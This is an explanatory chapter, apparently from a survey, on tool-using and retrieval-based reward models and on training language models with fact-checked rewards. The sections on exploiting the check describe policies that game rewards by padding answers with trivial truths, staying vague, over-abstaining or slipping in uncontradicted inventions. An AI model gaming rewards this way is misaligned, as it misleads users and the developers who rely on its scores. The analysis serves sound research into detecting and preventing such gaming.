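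Preference training can make a harm more common even when the harm is uncorrelated with reward. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers contain an invented quotation. Half of these quotations are vivid and raise the score by 0.5, and the other half are clumsy and lower it by 0.5. On average, answers with invented quotations score the same as the others, so the correlation is zero. But with β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the vivid ones by about 12 and nearly eliminates the clumsy ones, so the share of answers with an invented quotation rises from 10% to about 41%. Average scores would not reveal this problem, so a developer would need to fact-check the highest-scoring answers separately.

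## Reward models that search and run tools

A reward model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, can check some facts itself. Its score then depends on what the tools return as well as on the prompt and the answer. This helps only if the model makes the right tool calls and uses the results.

### The working cycle

Li and colleagues built an early example, called Themis, in 2023. They started from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and gave it seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia search and Google search. Suppose Themis had to score the claim that Norbert Pellgrave opened Wexcombe Pier in 1987. It would work as follows:

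1. The model writes a short thought about whether the answer needs checking and which tool would help. A date like this one calls for a search.
2. It writes the call, such as a Google search for "Wexcombe Pier opening".
3. The search runs, and the program adds the result to the model's input. The result might be a newspaper page from 1991 about the ceremony.
4. The model writes a rationale that compares the answer with the result. If it needs more information first, it can make another call.
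5. A final layer converts all of this text into a number.

A text-only reward model computes a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y. Themis also uses c, the record of thoughts, tool calls, results and reasoning, to compute r(x, y, c). Li and colleagues trained the score with the usual pairwise loss and added a second loss that taught the model to reproduce example tool calls and rationales, many of which GPT-4 wrote.

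They then tested Themis on 1,469 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. The table compares Themis with a text-only reward model that they built from Vicuna-7B and trained on the same pairs.

| Type of question | Text-only | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar and weather combined | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| Arithmetic | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Code | 88.4% | 99.5% |
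| Translation | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| All questions | 75.6% | 93.3% |

Translation accounts for about two-thirds of the overall gain. The fall in accuracy on Google questions is about ten of 134 pairs. Li and colleagues attribute it to the variety of sources, especially Reddit, which made these questions hard to learn alongside the others. When they trained a separate model on the Google pairs alone, search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. The Google pairs also came from human comparisons, and people did not necessarily prefer the more accurate answer, so a search could not always identify the preferred one.

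To test whether Themis used the tool results, the researchers altered some of them. In one case they changed the reported weather in New York from sunny to raining, which made the correct answer wrong. They report that accuracy, measured against the altered results, fell only slightly. Themis therefore relied closely on its tools, so a faulty weather service would have caused it to misjudge answers.

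### How a text-only model could pass a weather test

The weather questions were about details such as the temperature or humidity in a given city on a given day in June 2023. Without the weather records, a scorer should pick the right answer about half the time, but the text-only model was right 83.5% of the time. BERT-Large, a much older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 80.4%, so a large store of knowledge is unlikely to explain the high accuracy.

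The reward model may also have used two shortcuts that came from how the researchers made the data. They made each wrong answer by altering the correct one from the weather service, and some altered values may have looked implausible for the place or season. They also generated the questions by combining fixed lists of cities, dates and measurements with several wordings. If the same city and date appeared in both the training and test pairs, the reward model could have learned that day's weather from the training labels. Neither shortcut would help much in detecting a policy's own mistakes about other days.

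Surface cues can also mislead a text-only reward model. On translation questions, the text-only model chose correctly only 33.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 had written the wrong answers to these questions, and the model had probably learned to prefer some feature of GPT-4's writing.

Themis also did badly on unfamiliar data. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) ran it on new sets of answer pairs in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, and it agreed with the correct labels only 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They warn that their setup may have been at fault, and Themis's code tool needed test cases that their data did not include.

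### Choosing a tool by domain

Findeis and colleagues built their own system around existing judges, with no further training. A language model first answers questions about each of the two responses, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. This step, called domain routing, selects from three tools:

- The fact-checker splits a response into atomic claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. It is based on SAFE, an earlier automatic fact-checker.
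- The code tool runs the program in the response and can write its own tests for it.
- The maths tool also runs code, with instructions to check the calculations.

A language model then receives both responses and all the tool results and chooses the better response. If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary judge.

To test the fact-checker, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. They then put one to three errors into one answer by hand, changing names, numbers or dates while trying to keep the style the same, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. Because the same model wrote both answers, this design leaves fewer surface cues about which answer is correct than pairing a correct answer with a false one by a different writer.

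| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| LongFact, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The system rarely fell back on the ordinary judge, so the two LongFact rows end at almost the same figure. They differ mainly in how well the judge did alone. The detailed prompt, from a benchmark called ArenaHard, tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. That raised agreement by 15 points without any searches, probably because writing an answer helped the model recall stored facts. A developer who compared the fact-checker only with the simple prompt would greatly overestimate what search had added.

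Three human annotators also judged the LongFact pairs. They agreed with the correct label about 77% of the time when they chose a winner, but they declared a tie in 18% of cases. If ties were broken at random, their accuracy would be about 72%. The annotators were not experts, so careful checking by professionals might be more accurate.

The programming result has a different cause. The correct programs came from an existing collection, and GPT-4 had written the faulty ones. Without tools, every judge preferred the faulty programs more than half the time, perhaps because their style resembled the judges' own. Running the code removed most of that bias.

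### Tasks where tools did not help

On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than every version with tools, which agreed with the correct label only about 56% of the time. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4 judges already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered scores by up to 9 points. The researchers suggest that running the code introduced new errors.

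For general chat and safety questions, tools lowered agreement by at most about 2 points, because the router sent 73.9% of these cases back to the ordinary judge. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the failures that remained. The system picked the wrong tool in nine of them. For instance, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the refusal. The judge was wrong both with and without tools in 18 cases, and in six of these the system also picked an unsuitable tool.

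A GPT-4o judge with web search and a code interpreter, but no routing or separate checking steps, did no better than GPT-4o alone. With the detailed prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models use tools much better, so they may need less guidance.

### Checking only the differences

When two answers mostly agree, a fact-checker can save effort by checking only the claims on which they differ. If both say that Pellgrave was born in Wexcombe but they give different dates for the pier, only the date can make one answer more accurate than the other. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called RewardAgent. Its fact-checker lists the differences between two answers, writes queries about them, gathers evidence, which can come from Google or the language model's own memory, and scores each answer.

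A second checker handles instructions such as a word limit. It writes a short Python program to test whether the answer complies. Compliance is text-determined, so this program supplies a more reliable calculation but no outside facts. A router selects the checkers, and RewardAgent adds their results to the score of an ordinary reward model:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the ordinary score, aᵢ is the result from checker i, and the weights λ and wᵢ set how much each part counts. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1. Because the parts are added, a well-written answer can still outscore a more accurate one if its lead on the ordinary score is large enough.

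The ordinary reward model averaged 56.5% across three benchmarks, while RewardAgent, running on GPT-4o mini, averaged 72.5% without search. When RewardAgent used Google instead of its own memory, its average fell to 70.3%, and its accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of knowledge questions, fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. The researchers suggest that irrelevant pages misled the model. Chance may also explain some of the drop, because scores on two small sets of instruction-following questions moved by about 11 points in opposite directions.

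Most of the improvement on factual questions came from breaking the comparison into steps. When the researchers replaced the fact-checker with a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini for a score, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 52.9%, even though both versions relied on the same model's knowledge.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) gives further evidence that search can harm a model with good stored knowledge. In a small trial, models estimated statistics, such as health measurements, with and without web search. Search raised the median error by 140% for a Claude Sonnet model and by 77% for a Gemini Pro model. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models in that setting, seemed to improve, but the change could have been due to chance. The models were producing figures rather than judging answers, so the result may not apply fully to reward models.

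Routing errors greatly reduced accuracy for a weaker model. In a version of RewardAgent built on Llama 3 8B, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.9% to 73.1% when the researchers chose the right checker themselves. The same change added only about 2 points for the GPT-4o mini version.

### Training a judge to use its tools

Developers can also train a judge to decide when to call a tool. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to code execution. The judge writes a program, runs it and revises its reasoning based on the output, and reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts.

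*OpenReward* applies reinforcement learning to search. Its model, OpenRM, has 7 billion parameters and can search Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers before choosing between two long answers. The training reward is:

R = R_correct + λ · R_tool if the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise

R_correct is 1 for a correct verdict, R_tool is 1 for choosing a suitable tool, and λ is 0.5. A correct verdict earns 1 point, or 1.5 with the right tool. The researchers tried two simpler rewards, and both failed. When only the verdict counted, the model stopped searching and guessed. When the model could earn points for using a tool even if its verdict was wrong, it searched far too often.

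OpenRM chose the labelled answer 91.3% of the time on three new test sets covering Wikipedia topics, science and medicine. GPT-4o with tools chose it 62.8% of the time, and a reward model trained on the same data as OpenRM but without tools chose it 68.0% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how well OpenRM checks facts. For each training pair, the researchers had one language model answer a question with and without a source document, then labelled the answer written with the document as better. Such answers may contain more specific details or follow the document's phrasing, and a judge could learn to recognise those features instead of checking facts. Even a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.1, agreed with only 33% of the medical labels when it had no tools, so it usually preferred the answer written without the document. It may have misjudged the facts or favoured qualities that the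 labels didn't take into account.

OpenRM's large lead almost disappeared on two existing benchmarks with different kinds of questions, where it averaged 78.5% and the best competitor without tools averaged 78.1%. OpenRM had used far less training data, 27,000 examples against 420,000. In one published example, searching mattered little. OpenRM searched Wikipedia to compare two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture, then chose the answer it described as more detailed.

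### Searching only when unsure

A stronger system, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026), checks each claim in a single long answer. It uses a small model trained to list the claims, group those about the same person or event, and rate its confidence in each claim. If the model is highly confident about a whole group, it judges the claims from memory. Otherwise, it runs a search, writes a short memo of what it found, and uses the memo to judge every claim in the group.

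Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training examples. It had the correct label for each claim while it searched and reasoned, and the researchers discarded examples that gave the labels away. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels and differs from the training data. The F1 column shows the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
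|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B from memory | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Zheng and colleagues got an 8-billion-parameter model to perform slightly better than a much larger model that relied only on its training. SAFE searched more than 30 times as often and performed worse than both models. But EAVer still accepted over a third of the unsupported claims.

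### When the search or the reading fails

Suppose a search finds the decisive page with probability q, and the judge then uses it correctly with probability u. If either step fails, the judge guesses between two answers. Its accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · q · u

With q at 0.7 and u at 0.9, accuracy is 81.5%. A perfect search would raise it to 95%, but perfect use of the evidence would raise it only to 85%. If the two values were swapped, better use of the evidence would help more, so a developer needs to measure the two steps separately.

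*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims. The model first searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected. One search returned all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but accuracy was only 65% to 81%, depending on the dataset.

In 34 cases the system answered "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. It had the complete evidence in 33 of them. The judge declined to decide in 15 of these, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that automatic safety rules then overturned. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this but entered "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information"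 because no supporting passage was found.

When the model then had to search full collections, including about 21 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search methods did not recover the loss. Some sources were missing. Of 99 real-world claims with cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the archive.

Other evidence is hard to find with one query. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". One passage says that Mira founded Acme, another that she was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. The third mentions neither Acme nor Mira, so the scorer may have to find the first two before it can search for that one. But repeated searches don't guarantee progress. When an agent chose its own searches in the small Wikipedia collections, 99 of its 193 investigations ended because it repeated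 an earlier action.

The judge's verdict also changed on 20 of the 293 claims when the researchers sent identical requests a second time, even with settings meant to remove randomness. In training, the same answer could therefore earn different rewards.

A search can also return several pages that all rest on one mistake. If ten newspapers reprint an agency report that a court convicted Pellgrave, a scorer might count ten confirmations instead of one. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains reward models to recognise such copies. On its scale from 1 to 7, an answer should score no higher than 3 if all its support traces back to one source.

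### When the evidence contradicts the judge's memory

Even when a judge has the right page, it may rely on its memory instead. *Judging Against the Reference* measured how often this happens by giving 13 judges some false reference answers and telling them to mark by the reference regardless, so a candidate that matched a false reference should have passed.

GPT-4o graded 98.5% of science answers correctly when given the original references. Its accuracy fell to 49.8% when random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, replaced those references. It mostly erred by rejecting candidate answers that matched the new reference. With believable substitutes, its accuracy was about 77%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

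Larger models were not consistently more reliable. On the science questions with random substitutes, Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while a version that reasoned before answering lost 13.8. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1.

The substituted references were false, so a judge that rejected them was often correct. This tendency would help when a search returns a bad page, but it could also make a judge reject a correct page that contradicts its outdated or mistaken stored information. The judges followed the reference more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where their stored knowledge was probably weaker. A page naming Wexcombe's new mayor would therefore be more likely to change a verdict than a page correcting a long-standing error about the pier.

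## Training a policy on retrieval-checked rewards

A reward that uses evidence can make a policy more accurate, but it also reinforces anything else that passes the check. A scorer that ranks two existing answers well may still train a policy badly, because the policy keeps producing new answers and training favours whichever kinds score highest.

### Two ways to turn evidence into a reward

A claim-share reward is the fraction of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a version based on VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker. It works as follows:

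1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, a search program retrieves the four most relevant passages from web pages that the researchers stored in advance.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. The reward is S/T, where T is the number of claims and S is the number with support.

The researchers' own design, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), does not split the answer:

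1. The search program uses the whole answer to retrieve eight passages from the stored pages.
2. A language model compares the answer with the passages and looks for contradictions.
3. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

The binary reward gives no partial credit. It also doesn't penalize claims that the pages neither support nor contradict, whereas the claim-share reward does.

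### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks who opened Wexcombe Pier and when, and a stored newspaper page reports that Norbert Pellgrave opened it in 1991. The policy writes three answers.

| Answer | Claims supported | Claim-share reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Norbert Pellgrave, in 1987" | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Norbert Pellgrave, in 1991" | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | No claims | 0 | 1 |

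An answer with no claims has no share to compute, so the developer must choose a score for it. This example uses 0, a common choice.

Chen and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

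Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the order of the table, the answers' advantages are 0, 1.22 and −1.22 under the claim-share reward, and −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71 under the binary reward.

If the policy has not learned the date, the group may contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". The claim-share reward then gives a higher score to the wrong answers, which get half a point for naming Pellgrave, while the binary reward gives a higher score to "I don't know".

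The binary reward is the same for a correct answer and for "I don't know", so only the KL penalty keeps the policy answering. In ideal training, responses with equal rewards stay in the same proportions. Suppose the starting policy answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, answers correctly 30% of the time and declines 10% of the time. With a small β, training almost eliminates the wrong answers, so the policy answers correctly about 75% of the time and declines about 25% of the time. If it had started by answering wrongly 90% of the time and declining 10% of the time, it would end up declining almost every time. The policy can therefore learn to decline mainly on questions it would rarely answer correctly, even though nobody has measured which questions those are.

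### The Binary RAR experiment

Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They kept prompts whose recorded answers contained checkable facts, searched Google with each answer, and stored up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts that yielded fewer than three pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each policy's answers against these pages. Checking each answer in one pass made training two to four times as fast as with the claim-share reward.

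The paper compared Binary RAR with four other methods. Two used no reinforcement learning. One of these trained the policy to imitate the most accurate of eight answers, and the other applied direct preference optimization to pairs of more and less accurate answers. The remaining two methods used reinforcement learning, one with the claim-share reward and the other with a text-only judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

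The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The error columns show the percentage of claims in long answers that a separate fact-checker, using retrieved documents, did not judge correct. WildHallucinations contains questions about a wide range of people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers, and higher scores are better.

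| Training | Errors, biographies | Errors, WildHallucinations | Average error | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Imitating accurate answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Text-only judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Claim-share reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

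Binary RAR reduced the average error rate from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of about 39%. The paper also gives a starting rate of 76.2% for biographies alone. For Qwen3-4B, the average error rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7%.

Training reduced the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the policy dropped were therefore ones the fact-checker would have rejected.

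The claim-share reward reduced errors almost as much as Binary RAR, but general quality on AlpacaEval fell by 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for Binary RAR. Across ten benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, the average fell from 61.6 to 59.6 with the claim-share reward and rose to 62.2 with Binary RAR. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose average fell from 58.7 to 57.5 with the claim-share reward and to 58.2 with Binary RAR.

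A binary score alone did not preserve quality, which still fell when the researchers gave 1 to any answer with a claim share above one half and 0 to the rest. Quality also fell when they kept the whole-answer check but replaced the binary score with a rating from 0 to 10, because the policy learned to write in a style that the checker overrated. Binary RAR's advantage seems to come from combining a whole-answer check with a binary score.

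### More "I don't know" answers

The policy learned to decline many short questions that it would have answered incorrectly. The table covers PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Its percentages are calculated from the published error rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
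| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

For every 100 PopQA questions, the policy gave about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, that accuracy rose from 49.4% to 60.9%, but the drop in correct answers was larger. When told to guess, the policy was slightly more accurate on both tests than before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

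### A second team's results

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. They measured an F1 score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, capped at a target.

| Model | Before training | Claim-share reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
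| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Binary RAR helped the Llama model considerably but had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, which had improved so much in the original experiment. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain this, since removing false claims and keeping correct ones should raise F1 too. Luo and colleagues used different training prompts, so the large original gains may depend on details of the data or the training run.

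### Training on a reward without evidence

Training with the text-only judge made the policy's long answers less accurate. The average error rate rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 68.1% for Qwen3-4B. In one published example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on its ten-point scale. A policy could raise its score more by adding detail than by getting the facts right.

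The text-only judge rated overall quality, whereas the Binary RAR checker had web pages and looked only for errors, so some of the difference in results may come from the instructions rather than the pages. A cleaner test would give the same checker the same instructions with and without the pages. On short questions, training Qwen3-8B with the text-only judge reduced its error rate slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4%.

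*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write short biographies. One was trained with ArmoRM, a text-only reward model, and the other with a checker that compared every claim with Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of facts each version got right.

| Training | Four-sentence biographies | Eight-sentence biographies |
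|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 65.3% |
| ArmoRM | 65.4% | 72.3% |
| Checking every claim | 78.6% | 86.7% |

A reward computed without evidence can therefore improve accuracy in some settings, perhaps because the reward model has stored some of the facts or recognises the style of careful answers. The reward computed with evidence did much better in both settings here.

### How a policy can exploit the check

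Three more answers about Wexcombe Pier show how a policy could earn a high reward without being more useful or more truthful.

| Answer | Claim-share reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong date, Pellgrave's name and eight obvious truths, such as that a pier extends over water | 0.9 | 0 |
| "It opened in the twentieth century" | 1 | 1 |
| The correct name and date, and an invented crowd of 3,000 that no stored page mentions | 0.67 | 1 |

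Padding a response with easy true claims raises its claim-share reward because any error becomes a smaller share of the total. The binary reward removes this incentive, since no number of true claims can make up for a contradiction.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined padding in FactGRPO, a method whose reward includes S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. One supported claim scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9, so adding true claims raises the reward even when the answer contains no errors. The reward also includes a relevance score, but it had little influence. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Other models that gave long answers produced them about as often, so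 the study shows that padding raises the reward but not that training increased padding.

Vague answers score well under both designs because they are hard to contradict. Chen and colleagues found that the claim-share reward led to general, superficial text. The binary reward also encourages short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims has a 35% chance of being fully correct, and one with thirty has a 4% chance. The expected share of correct claims is 90% at either length.

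A stronger KL penalty can limit this effect. In one test, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers when β was 0.001 but stayed informative when β was 0.003.

Another remedy is to reward the policy for including the information the user needs. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a checklist of information for each question. They first trained Qwen3-4B with only an all-or-nothing reward for support, then tried a mixed reward that weighted full support at 50%, coverage of the checklist at 40% and a comparison with the original model's answer at 10%.

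| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist coverage | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 37.6% |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |

The support-only reward almost doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the policy left out more of what users needed and became worse at creative writing. Quality stayed stable under Binary RAR. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues failed an answer for any unsupported sentence, while Binary RAR failed it only for a contradiction. The mixture improved all three measures but lost most of the gain in support.

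Training can also make a policy abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) analyses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On hard questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always has a positive advantage. The policy can end up abstaining on nearly every question, and learning then stops because every response in a group gets the same reward.

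*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counters this by varying the reward for abstaining from question to question. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Before training, the researchers estimate the policy's chance p of answering correctly, and abstaining earns 1 − p, minus an adjustment for each batch of questions. If we ignore that adjustment, the policy earns more on average by answering when p is above one half and by abstaining when p is below it.

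### When the sources are silent

The Binary RAR instructions give a score of 1 to information that is absent from the documents but does not contradict them. This avoids penalizing true claims that the search missed, but it also leaves invented claims unpenalized. If the policy adds that a court convicted Pellgrave of fraud, a page about the pier's opening won't contradict it, and the answer still scores 1.

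The gap is largest for obscure people, because few pages could contradict a claim about them. Training would not have corrected it, because Chen and colleagues discarded prompts with little coverage. They also chose the stored pages by searching for the original WildChat answer, so those pages might not cover a new subject that the policy raised.

The results suggest that the policy did not exploit this gap much in ordinary biographies. The final fact-checker counted unsupported claims as errors, and these errors fell from about 21 per biography to 5. The test does not show what the policy would write about someone with no public record.

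Counting unsupported claims as false closes the gap but penalises true claims that lack support. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, two people independently checked 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A claim-share reward based on that checker would often discourage true statements. The source matters too, because passages from the subject's Wikipedia article supported only about two-fifths of the biographical claims that a web search had supported.

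### KnowRL and facts in the reasoning

A policy can reach a correct answer through false reasoning, and a reward for the final answer alone would reinforce both. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, therefore checked the written reasoning as well. GPT-4o mini split it into atomic facts and compared them with a knowledge base. The total reward was the sum of three parts:

- 1 for the correct format, or −1 otherwise
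- 2 for a correct final answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer
- the share of facts in the reasoning that the knowledge base supported

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Sixty-one wrong answers became refusals, while the number of correct answers stayed at five.

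The fact check contributed little to this result. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers after training with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and facts in the reasoning | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 58.3% |

Checking the reasoning without scoring the final answer made errors more common. Adding the check to the other two parts of the reward removed nine wrong answers on SimpleQA but added 52 on the Chinese test. The reward for refusing had a much larger effect. When refusals earned −1 instead of 1, with all three parts still in place, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 78.7%.

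Amatya and colleagues reproduced the general pattern, but their own training runs collapsed into refusals when they used the released learning rate or skipped an initial imitation stage. They also trained KnowRL and four other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them on short questions and long answers. No method substantially improved on the original model, and KnowRL reduced the share of supported claims in biographies from 35.1% to 28.1%. They trained each method only once, with smaller budgets than the original papers, and did not test Binary RAR.

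### Counting names in a corpus

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CorVer, a system that uses counts from Wikipedia instead of a language model that compares claims with evidence. CorVer extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, such as "Pellgrave" and "Wexcombe Pier", and uses an infini-gram index of Wikipedia to count how often their words appear near each other.

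| Appearances together | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 0.1 |

In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20, so the count is informative but often wrong. CorVer also doesn't check the relation between the two names, so "Pellgrave opened Wexcombe Pier" and "Pellgrave demolished Wexcombe Pier" get the same reward. If few Wikipedia articles mention Pellgrave, both sentences get a penalty.

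Fan and colleagues combined these counts with a reward for matching a known correct answer. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five sets of questions. Averaged over Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, their method, CorVer, reached 35.5% accuracy after 1 hour 49 minutes of training, while the best of four rival methods reached 32.0% after about ten hours.

The counts contributed to the gains. For a small Llama model, accuracy on the TriviaQA questions rose from 57.8% to 66.2% with the full reward, but only to 59.6% without the counts. However, CorVer penalises refusals as heavily as wrong answers, so the policy gains nothing by declining a question instead of answering it wrongly. The accuracy figures also do not separate false answers from refusals, which makes them hard to compare with results for Binary RAR and KnowRL, which reward abstention.

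### Checking the weakest claim

An answer is entirely correct if its least reliable claim is correct. With R(c) equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, an all-or-nothing reward is:

reward = minimum of R(c) over all claims c in the answer

A scorer that could always find the weakest claim would need to check only that one. RLAC trains a second language model, called a critic, to find it:

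1. The policy writes a biography.
2. The critic names one fact that it predicts is wrong.
3. An outside checker compares that fact with Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Training updates both models, so the critic adapts as the policy's mistakes change.

For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, this method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, slightly above the 86.7% from checking every claim. It needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. Average errors per biography fell from 12.0 to 3.0, and correct facts rose from 22.5 to 24.3. The main test covered only 50 people, all with Wikipedia biographies, so it does not show how well the method works where records are scarce.

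Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with a frozen critic. The policy got 82.5% of facts correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a trained critic, but partly by saying less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6. When the researchers kept training the critic but replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the original model's 61.9%.

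## Deciding when a reward signal needs outside information

To choose a reward signal, a developer needs to know which facts are missing from the prompt and answer, whether the scorer is likely to have stored them, and where to find them if it hasn't.

| Harm | What the text shows | What stored knowledge may add | Evidence that settles it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
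| Insults, threats and toxic language | The wording and its target | Slang and coded terms | Usually none; for reclaimed slurs, who is speaking to whom | Whose reaction counts |
| Contradicting a supplied document | Both texts | The meaning of technical terms | The document, already in the prompt | How loose a paraphrase may be |
| False statements | The claim and any inconsistency | Older, well-known facts | A dated record or a program's output | Which source to trust when sources disagree |
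| Lies | The statement | Little | Signs of what the policy had available as it wrote, such as its activations | How strong those signs must be |
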